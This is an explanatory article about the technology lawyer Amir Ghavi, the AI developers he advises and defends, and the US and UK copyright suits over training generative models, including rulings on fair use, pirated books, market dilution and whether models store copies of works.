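# Amir Ghavi on the copyright lawsuits against AI developers

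## Who Amir Ghavi is, whom he represents and what the lawsuits are about

Amir Ghavi is a New York technology lawyer who has defended AI developers against copyright suits and comments publicly on those suits. The plaintiffs are artists, authors, photo agencies, news publishers and record companies, who allege that developers copied their work without permission to build generative AI, which produces text, images or music in reply to a prompt. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a running map of the litigation, shows 139 suits in US courts as of 31 August 2026. In all his known court work in this field, Ghavi has represented defendants, so he comments on it as counsel to one side.

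His practice is mainly technology transactions rather than litigation. This work covers licences for data and software, joint ventures, acquisitions, and advice on how a company may build or use a product. He was a partner at Fried Frank (Fried, Frank, Harris, Shriver & Jacobson), where he co-headed the technology transactions group. On 3 February 2025 Paul Hastings (2025) announced that he had joined as a partner to launch a similar practice. According to the firm's biography of him, *Amir R. Ghavi*, he belongs to its corporate department, studied neuroscience and philosophy at Emory University, and took his law degree at Cornell in 2006. He gives seminars on AI and the law at Cornell Tech and the MIT Sloan School of Management, and sits on the board of Mastodon, the non-profit behind the social network of the same name.

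### Clients he advises and clients he defends

AABANY's *Amir Ghavi*, a profile for the 2023 conference of the Asian American Bar Association of New York, calls him "chief outside counsel" for Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion; Cohere, which builds language models for businesses; and the photo-editing company Picsart. MIT Technology Review's *Amir Ghavi*, a speaker profile from 2024, still lists Stability AI and Cohere. A February 2025 announcement by his firm, Paul Hastings, lists ten technology companies as his clients: G42, Microsoft, Bloomberg, Snowflake, T-Mobile, Mistral AI, Cohere, Liquid AI, Palantir and Infosys. Stability AI is not among them, but the firm did not present the list as complete.

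None of this is a reliable guide to whom he defends, because a company can pay one lawyer to negotiate a data licence and hire a different firm when it is sued. Paul Hastings separately mentioned his defence of AI model developers in several suits, but named neither the developers nor the suits. Bloomberg Law's *Paul Hastings Hires Fried Frank AI Guru for New Tech Practice* (2025) reports that he had represented Bloomberg LP, the publication's parent company, in litigation. Ghavi's name is on court filings in at least three cases: *Andersen v. Stability AI*, *Getty Images v. Stability AI* in Delaware, and *Huckabee v. Bloomberg*.

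### Fair use, training claims and output claims

Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it, and training a model involves copying. The developer downloads the works, stores them, and runs them through a program that adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it will produce. Developers mostly do not deny this. They rely on fair use, the US defence that permits some copying without permission. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) treats the application of that defence to training as the central issue in the litigation. (Cleary Gottlieb is a defence firm here; it has acted for Meta.)

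Section 107 of the Copyright Act gives judges four factors to weigh:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Commercial copying counts against the defendant. Transformative use, meaning copying that serves a new purpose or character, counts in the defendant's favour. The stock example is Google's scanning of millions of library books to build a search index, which a federal appeals court held to be fair in 2015.
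2. The nature of the work. Novels and paintings get more protection than factual writing, and unpublished work more than published.
3. The amount taken. Training usually takes the whole work, so the argument is over whether the new purpose required that much.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

The fourth factor is hard to apply because the parties disagree about which harms count. A model might give readers copies of a book, in which case the author plainly loses sales. It might also deprive the author of a fee for licensing the book as training data, if such a market exists. Or it might fill the market with competing books that copy none of the author's sentences, a theory of harm known as market dilution.

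Courts do not decide fair use by tallying the factors. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, an early dispute over AI training, the court considered each factor in turn, and Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* identifies the first and fourth as the important ones. It also describes fair use as a mixed question of law and fact. The outcome can therefore differ between AI cases, depending on the kind of work, how the developer obtained it and the evidence of lost sales.

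The claims described so far concern training data, the works from which a model learns. A training claim is about copies the developer made before any customer used the model, and it can succeed even if the model never reproduces any of the plaintiff's work. An output claim is about what the model produces afterwards. The plaintiff has to show that a particular output is substantially similar to protected expression in a particular work, and an artist's general style does not count as protected expression. The publisher Ziff Davis makes both claims against OpenAI, as separate counts, according to the court's *Opinion and Order* (2025). MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026*, by lawyers at Morrison & Foerster, describes the litigation as shifting from training claims towards output claims and gives Disney's case against Midjourney as an example.

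Some plaintiffs also argue that the trained model is itself an infringing copy of everything it learned from. Others challenge how the developer acquired the works, particularly downloads from shadow libraries, which are websites that offer pirated books. A court could accept that training is fair use and still hold a developer liable for the downloads.

### The suits with Ghavi's name on the docket

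The artists' case grew out of an earlier lawsuit over the coding assistant Copilot. Matthew Butterick, a font designer with a long-lapsed law licence, and the lawyer Joseph Saveri sued Copilot's makers in November 2022. They then looked for other products with the same copyright problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI's Billion-Dollar Copyright Battle Starts With a Font Designer*. On 13 January 2023 three visual artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI, the image-generator company Midjourney and the art-sharing site DeviantArt in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The artists allege that the companies' models learned from billions of images scraped from the internet without permission. Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI* notes that they also objected to outputs "in the style" of their work. The suit was a proposed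 class action on behalf of everyone in the same position, and seven more artists joined in an amended complaint.

According to the law firm Finnegan, the plaintiffs in *Andersen* allege that Stability AI acquired copyrighted images, trained Stable Diffusion on them, and kept compressed copies of them inside the model. Stability AI denies that the model stores any images.

Ghavi (2023), in *Application for Admission of Attorney Pro Hac Vice*, asked the California court on 31 January to let him appear for Stability AI, Inc. Admission pro hac vice allows a lawyer who belongs to another state's bar to appear in one case only. Stability AI's *Notice of Motion, Motion to Dismiss, and Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2023), from April, lists him among five lawyers. A motion to dismiss is a request to end a claim early because, even if its facts are true, the law gives no remedy. Ghavi's colleague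 Paul Schoenhard signed the motion, so it is the company's argument and not a statement of Ghavi's own views. Against the claim of direct infringement, the lawyers argued that copyright registrations were missing and that the case about output images was weak. The motion has no section on fair use. Fair use depends on evidence about purposes and markets, so courts usually reach it at summary judgment, a ruling without trial when the facts that matter are not in dispute.

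The parties' *Joint Request to Appear in Person* (2023), dated 7 July 2023, lists Ghavi again. Stability AI's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' First Amended Complaint* (2024), dated 8 February 2024, lists lawyers from Morrison & Foerster and Lex Lumina, but not Ghavi or anyone else from Fried Frank. He seems to have left the company's defence in *Andersen* about a year or more before he changed firms. The 2024 conference profile still described him as Stability AI's outside counsel, so he may have gone on advising the company, or the profile may have been out of date.

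Getty Images, the stock-photo agency, took legal action against Stability AI in Britain and the United States. On 16 January 2023 Getty's British company opened a pre-filing procedure against Stability AI Ltd over the training and release of Stable Diffusion, and that dispute reached trial in London in June 2025. English law has no general fair-use defence, so the London case could not be decided on the four fair-use factors. On 3 February 2023 Getty's American company sued Stability AI, Inc. in Delaware, and in March it added Stability AI Ltd as a defendant. Stability AI's *Defendants' Opening Brief in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss or Transfer* (2023) gives the 2023 dates.

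Getty Images' *Amended Complaint* in the American case alleges that Stability AI copied more than 12 million works. As evidence, Getty cites the distorted version of its watermark that appears on some of the generated images. Knowing Machines' *Getty Images v. Stability AI* explains that Getty is making a trademark claim as well as a copyright one, because it argues that the mark confuses people about where the images come from.

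Ghavi joined the Delaware defence within a week. Stability AI's *Motion and Order for Admission Pro Hac Vice* (2023), dated 9 February, seeks admission for him and three Fried Frank colleagues, and the opening brief of 2 May lists him as "of counsel" alongside the local Delaware lawyers. The brief argues that the Delaware court had no jurisdiction over the British company and should dismiss the suit or transfer it to the Northern District of California, where *Andersen* was already pending. This brief does not argue fair use either. Getty eventually moved to the California court voluntarily. The litigation blog IP/DE (2025) reported that Getty gave notice in August 2025 that it was dropping the Delaware action, and Law360's *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Ltd. et al* (2025) dates the new California suit to 14 August.

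In the third case, Mike Huckabee, the former governor of Arkansas, and a group of religious authors sued Meta, Bloomberg, Microsoft and the EleutherAI Institute, a research non-profit, on 17 October 2023 over Books3, a dataset that included their books. Knowing Machines' *Huckabee v. Meta* reports the plaintiffs' argument that the companies' language models could not function without Books3 and are therefore infringing derivative works, another version of the theory that the model itself is a copy. Meta, Microsoft and EleutherAI left the New York docket on 28 December 2023, and Bloomberg remained.

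The docket on PacerMonitor (2023), with a counsel list from April 2024, matches the client list and shows Ghavi and two Fried Frank colleagues representing Bloomberg L.P. and Bloomberg Finance L.P. It is less clear what happened to the work when he moved to Paul Hastings. Law360's *Huckabee et al v. Bloomberg L.P. et al* (2023) and *Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al* both list Fried Frank but not Paul Hastings. Both lists still include firms whose part in the case ended long ago, so they would probably include Paul Hastings if it had appeared. Yet his Paul Hastings biography describes him as "currently" representing developers as defendants, without naming a case.

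### The suits against OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft

The best-known suits over language models have other defendants. In the summer of 2023, the novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in California, and the comedian Sarah Silverman followed with the writers Christopher Golden and Richard Kadrey. The Authors Guild sued in New York that September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI copied books to train its models and took many of them from shadow libraries. The cases are now combined in New York, and the plaintiffs have also challenged ChatGPT's outputs. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Seeks to Toss Claims it Says Broadened Merged AI Suits* (2025) describes OpenAI's objection that they were treating these outputs as a "separate, independent basis" for infringement.

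Silverman, Golden and Kadrey also sued Meta in July 2023, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, over the books Meta used to train its Llama models.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023 in the federal court in Manhattan. It alleges that they used millions of its articles for training and that the resulting products can reproduce passages of its journalism almost word for word. Microsoft is a defendant because it supplied OpenAI with computing power and built OpenAI's models into its own products.

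Ghavi's 2025 client list also includes Microsoft, but that doesn't show that he represents it against the Times. The *Huckabee* docket lists Ghavi as counsel for Bloomberg, and lawyers from Faegre Drinker and from Orrick, Herrington & Sutcliffe for its co-defendant Microsoft. Cohere has been Ghavi's client since at least 2023, but a trade report names Orrick as its defence counsel in a suit by the news publisher Advance Local Media.

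## What Ghavi has said about the lawsuits and their meaning for developers

Ghavi has discussed the copyright suits in public, but very little of what he said is available in writing. There is no readily traceable quotation from him about *Andersen*, *Getty Images*, *Huckabee* or the suits against OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. There is also none about whether training is fair use, who will win, how long the suits will take, whether they will end in rulings, settlements or legislation, or what developers should do about data, licences and risk in the meantime.

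His longest known discussion of the subject is a 58-minute podcast interview, The Futurists' *AI goes to Court*, released on 18 August 2023. The show notes describe him as a key attorney for AI companies in copyright battles in the United States and elsewhere. They list the topics as policy, precedent and "the likely future of AI from a legal perspective", but do not report his views on them, and The Futurists offers no transcript. When the episode came out, Stability AI, one of his clients, was waiting for a ruling on the motions to dismiss in *Andersen*, which the judge had heard a month earlier.

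Ghavi had a half-hour session, also called "AI Goes to Court", at an MIT Technology Review conference on 22 May 2024. The conference's profile of him still listed Stability AI as a client. The session listing, MIT Technology Review's *AI Goes to Court* (2024), predicts that the pending cases will set precedents and that the decisions will "guide and control the use of AI going forward". This seems to forecast rulings rather than settlements, but the listing is unsigned and does not attribute it to Ghavi.

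Reporters evidently consult him too. AABANY's 2023 profile calls him a resource for the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times, MIT Technology Review, WIRED and Billboard, but it cites no articles, so it doesn't show what he told them.

After moving to Paul Hastings in February 2025, Ghavi gave an interview to Legaltech News, a trade publication. According to the firm's summary, he discussed the different challenges that the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, may pose for different companies, and their need for more clarity about it. The summary comes closest to a traceable view from him on what developers face, but it concerns regulation rather than copyright and does not mention the American lawsuits.

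### Advocacy: Stability AI's defence in *Andersen*

The arguments that follow are a client's, and are not evidence of what Ghavi personally thinks about AI and copyright.

Center for Art Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Artists' Intellectual Property* (2024) explains that Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt each filed a separate motion. Other published summaries tend to credit arguments to "the defendants" as a group, so it can be hard to tell who argued what. The points below about registration and output images appear in Stability AI's own motion. The others come from the group summaries, and Stability AI may have worded them differently.

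A court deciding a motion to dismiss assumes the alleged facts are true, so the defence had to show that the artists' complaint failed even on those facts. It could not win the motion with engineers' testimony about Stable Diffusion.

The motion first argued that copyright registrations were missing. The owner of an American work generally has to register the copyright before suing for infringement. This argument is narrow, but where it applies, it defeats the infringement claim regardless of what the developer did with the picture. The defendants also objected that the artists had not identified which of their works were used in training, according to the trade publication SHOOTonline. That objection is hard for artists to answer because a developer knows far more about its training data than they do.

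K&L Gates' *Recent Trends in Generative Artificial Intelligence Litigation in the United States* (2023) summarises the defendants' next argument, that their models do not copy or store images. They said that training analyses the properties of images found online to produce parameters, which the model later uses to create a new image from a text prompt.

The artists alleged that the model contains compressed copies of their work. If it does, a company that distributes the model is also distributing their work, even if no user ever generates anything resembling it. According to Perkins Coie's *Recent Rulings in AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2024), the defendants replied that the allegation seemed to contradict the artists' own explanation of how a diffusion model works.

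To train such a model, the developer adds random noise to an image, and the model learns to predict the noise so that it can be removed. After many repetitions across a huge number of images, the model can start from pure noise and remove it in stages, guided by the prompt, to produce a picture that fits the words. A complaint that describes training this way is describing a program that learns general regularities, and it needs some further fact to support the claim that the program stores compressed copies of the pictures. This was probably the defence's best argument at that stage, because it relied on the complaint itself and did not require the judge to accept the companies' version of the technology.

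The motion also challenged the claim about output images. The artists argued that everything the model produces is an infringing derivative work, meaning a new work based on an existing one, because it derives from the training images. That argument is much harder to defend if the model holds no copies, and the artists would then have to prove substantial similarity for each output.

None of this rebuts the training claim, which does not depend on what the finished model contains. Stability AI would eventually need a defence to that claim, such as fair use. The training claim was the main one against the company to survive the judge's ruling that October.

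## How the courts have ruled on the points he argues

No predictions by Ghavi could be found, so the rulings can be compared only with his clients' filings. His clients do not argue fair use in the motions that list him, so the comparison covers only whether models and outputs infringe. Most of the American rulings come from single trial judges, whose decisions do not bind other courts.

### Is training transformative?

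Developers describe training as analysis. They copy a book to extract statistical patterns in how words follow one another, whereas a reader buys it for entertainment or instruction. Rights holders reply that those patterns come from the authors' expression, which copyright protects, and that developers profit from a product that generates the same kind of writing. They rely on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation, under which a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original usually needs some further justification.

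Two federal judges in San Francisco sided with the developers on this point in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors against the maker of the Claude models, Judge William Alsup found the training use "spectacularly" transformative and compared it to a person reading books and then writing new ones. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies of their work, and Alsup said it would have been a different case if they had.

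Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found training highly transformative and ruled for Meta. He gave that finding less weight than Alsup did, because he thought market harm usually mattered more. His ruling covered only the thirteen authors who had sued, because the case was not a class action.

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, by contrast, Judge Stephanos Bibas held in February 2025 that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes from Thomson Reuters' legal database, Westlaw, and that its use was not fair. Headnotes are short summaries, written by Westlaw's editors, of the points of law in each court opinion. Ross wanted to build a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from opinions. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a question with four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor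 used thousands of headnotes to write the questions. Bibas stressed that the AI before him was not generative.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld his decision on 29 September 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reported that this was the first ruling by a US appeals court on fair use in AI training. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and set out to compete directly with their owner. It ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

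Ross could not easily deny that the two products competed. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, it conceded at the June hearing that they were "at some level" the same to a user. Ross relied instead on the Third Circuit's April 2026 decision that a website's word-for-word republication of building standards was probably fair use. The website republished the standards to tell people what the law required, and the standards body had failed to prove that it lost sales.

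Before the hearing, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, described three ways *Ross* differs from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: the tool generates nothing, headnotes involve relatively little creativity, and the two products compete more directly. These differences are real, but Ross lost even though its users never saw a headnote, because its search engine returned only passages from uncopyrighted opinions. A developer therefore cannot count on winning in the Third Circuit just because its product's output contains none of the plaintiff's text.

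Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that lawyers expect other litigants to test the ruling's reach almost immediately. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, Madigan (2026) argued that the court's fair use analysis should worry generative AI defendants (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, a group that favours fair use, criticised the decision on fair use and on merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reported that Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the three judges "asked the wrong question" at every turn.

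### Does the source of the copies matter?

Anthropic bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It also downloaded more than seven million copies from shadow libraries. Developers argue that a copy made for a fair use is itself fair, wherever it came from. The authors answered that Anthropic could have paid for the books, and that a later use does not excuse taking them.

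Alsup ruled that scanning the purchased books was fair use, since Anthropic had merely replaced paper copies it owned with digital ones, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic had kept books in that library even after deciding not to train on them, so he did not accept that training explained all of the copying. He ordered a trial over the pirated copies.

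Meta had also used shadow libraries, but Chhabria judged its downloads in light of their eventual purpose of training AI, and they did not defeat its fair-use defence. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed books to others while downloading them over a file-sharing network. The two judges sit in the same district, and their approaches are hard to reconcile.

In July 2025 Alsup allowed the claims over pirated books to proceed as a class action, which exposed Anthropic to damages on hundreds of thousands of works. In September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a settlement covering about 482,460 books. That is far fewer than the seven million copies it downloaded, partly because the downloads included duplicates and partly because only books with timely copyright registrations qualified.

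The payment comes to about $3,109 per book, before legal fees and any split between author and publisher. US law lets a copyright owner claim statutory damages, a sum within a fixed range for each work, without proving a loss. The table applies that range to the same number of books.

| Basis | Per book | Total for 482,460 books |
|---|---:|---:|
| Statutory minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement | about $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
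| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

Anthropic paid about four times the ordinary minimum for statutory damages and about 2% of the maximum for wilful infringement. The price reflects the risk of a trial over piracy, so it is a poor guide to what a licence for training would cost. The settlement also meant that no appeals court would review Alsup's reasoning in the case on either training or piracy. It set no precedent, although the unsigned listing for Ghavi's 2024 conference session had predicted that the pending cases would.

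### What counts as market harm?

Developers say the fourth fair use factor covers only sales lost to copies of the work. Rights holders want courts to count lost training fees and market dilution as well.

Alsup rejected both. He compared the complaint about competing works to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing books. In his view, copyright law exists to encourage original writing and does not protect authors from such competition.

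Chhabria thought the comparison missed the difference in scale, because a teacher does not let one pupil produce countless novels in a fraction of the usual time. Under his theory of market dilution, a developer trains a model on romance or spy novels, users cheaply generate large numbers of similar books, and typical human-written ones lose sales. Agatha Christie's sales might survive this, but an unknown writer might never find enough readers to keep going. He concluded that in many cases developers would need to pay for the works they train on.

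Meta won anyway, because the authors had barely raised the dilution theory and had no meaningful evidence for it. They had concentrated on other harms, which Chhabria rejected. Meta's Llama models would not reproduce more than about 50 words of any of their books, even when testers tried to extract the text. He also refused to count lost fees for licensing the books as training data, an argument he considered circular: an owner loses a fee only if the law already entitles the owner to charge one. His remarks on dilution were therefore unnecessary to the result, and he acknowledged that no court had decided a case on that theory.

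Bibas had taken a third position in *Ross*, counting harm to a potential market for AI training data, which neither San Francisco judge would do. That market was perhaps easier to see in his case, since Thomson Reuters had used its headnotes to train its own search product.

The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress and registers copyrights, had endorsed the dilution theory in a pre-publication report in May 2025, a month before the two San Francisco rulings. It cited the speed and scale at which AI systems generate content, but acknowledged that the theory was untested. It also counted lost licensing fees as a harm where a market for licences existed or was likely to develop. The Office expected some training to be fair use and some not, and treated the knowing use of pirated copies as a point against the developer.

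The Trump administration dismissed the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report appeared, and she has challenged her removal. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), a court filing, calls the report's reasoning "threadbare" and says it deserves no deference. It argues that Chhabria merged two separate uses, training a model and producing output with it. According to the filing, training shows nothing to the public, so it cannot replace anyone's book, and an output that resembles no particular book takes nothing that copyright protects. It gives the example of Joan Didion, who typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked and owed him nothing for her later books.

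The Didion example has the same weakness as Alsup's comparison to schoolchildren, since it leaves out the scale that worried Chhabria. The point about protected expression is harder to answer. No author owns the romance genre, so sales lost to other romances are not obviously a copyright injury. But under section 107, courts must consider the effect of the use on the market for the work, and the section does not limit this to effects caused by similar works.

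### Do models or outputs infringe?

On 30 October 2023, Judge William Orrick accepted Stability AI's arguments in *Andersen* about registration and output images. He dismissed the copyright claims of Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, who had not registered their works, and doubted that every output could infringe if it did not resemble a particular picture. He also found the allegation about compressed copies unclear. He let Sarah Andersen's training claim against Stability AI proceed and allowed the artists to amend most of the other claims.

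The amended complaint did better. On 12 August 2024, when Ghavi's name no longer appeared on Stability AI's filings, Orrick accepted as plausible the theory that the model itself contains protected works. He also let the artists pursue a claim that Stability AI had induced others to infringe. The artists had quoted its former chief executive as saying that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. Orrick dismissed other claims, including those over the removal of copyright information. The case moved on to discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Neither order decided fair use or found that the model actually stores pictures.

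A London judge has examined that factual question with evidence, in Getty's case against Stability AI. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that, before she ruled, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom and abandoned its claims over both training and outputs. That left secondary infringement, which in English law includes importing or dealing in an "infringing copy". Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such a copy because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright.

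In her judgment of 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's claim that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy. She accepted that intangible things such as software can be infringing copies, but held that a model which does not store or reproduce the works is not one. Her finding supports what Stability AI had told the California court about its technology, although it rests on a British statute and does not bind Judge Orrick. The law firm CMS reported that Getty won a trademark claim over its watermark, limited to early versions of Stable Diffusion.

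The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which she said had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*). Getty contends that an infringing copy need not contain a copy of the work. It was due to argue this in the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). Winning the appeal would not revive the training claim Getty withdrew. Its American suit, which does challenge training, was still at the pre-trial stage when the law firm Mills & Reeve reviewed the litigation after the London judgment.

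A week after the London judgment, the Munich regional court reached a different result. It held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs, and that the memorised text counted as a reproduction inside the model. The judgments conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court had evidence that simple prompts made the models output the lyrics. Whether a model contains a copy may depend on the work and the model.

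Outputs can also infringe without repeating an article word for word. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon in New York refused to dismiss news publishers' claims over summaries produced by Cohere's models. The publishers said readers could use the summaries in place of the articles. Cohere replied that the summaries conveyed facts, which copyright doesn't protect. McMahon found some examples followed the articles' wording and structure closely enough for the claim to continue, but she has not decided whether they infringe. Ghavi advises Cohere, but another firm defended it in this suit.

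### *New York Times v. OpenAI*

The Times's suit raises almost all these disputes. In an opinion of 4 April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let most of it continue. He declined to dismiss the claims over copying more than three years old, which OpenAI had argued were brought too late. He also let the Times pursue its claim that OpenAI and Microsoft share responsibility for infringement by their users, but he dismissed some claims over the removal of copyright information. He did not rule on fair use, because the companies had not asked him to dismiss the central training claim altogether.

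The parties put that question to Stein in September 2026, when they moved for summary judgment. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, OpenAI relied on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, argued that copyright does not protect reported facts, and cited studies suggesting that ChatGPT's answers do not replace the newspaper. Microsoft made similar claims about its Copilot assistant. The Times denied that the training was transformative and said that the plaintiffs in the two California cases had failed to show competition from outputs. It also urged him to follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, the appeals court above his, rather than two trial judges in California.

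The Justice Department, on behalf of the United States, filed the 1 September brief supporting fair use. The department, which does not claim to be neutral, cited a national interest in American dominance in AI and warned that licensing fees would leave training to the largest companies. Its main authority was the Second Circuit's 2015 decision on Google's book scanning. That decision binds Stein, so the Times's appeal to higher courts does not automatically favour the newspaper. The department also conceded that some outputs might not be transformative if they reconstruct an original work, and asked the court to judge them separately from training.

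Four weeks later the Third Circuit ruled against Ross, whose product had not shown the copied headnotes to the public either. Stein need not follow that decision, and he could distinguish it because a general-purpose chatbot does far more than a newspaper. But the publishers can cite it as an appellate ruling in which a competing purpose defeated fair use. In their opposition, news organisations told Stein that the companies wanted freedom to copy entire articles, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

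OpenAI published extracts from 20 supporting briefs on 30 October, including the government's. Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that OpenAI mentioned none filed for the publishers. OpenAI also left out a brief that the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, had asked to file in support of neither side. The foundation considers the training behind ChatGPT probably fair, but not the chatbot's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers. A court that agreed could rule for OpenAI on training and still hold it liable for that practice.

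Stein had not ruled when Rijo wrote on 2 November 2026. The publishers are suing over 10.8 million works. If they won on all of them and the court counted each as a separate work, damages at the ordinary statutory minimum of $750 per work would total $8.1 billion.
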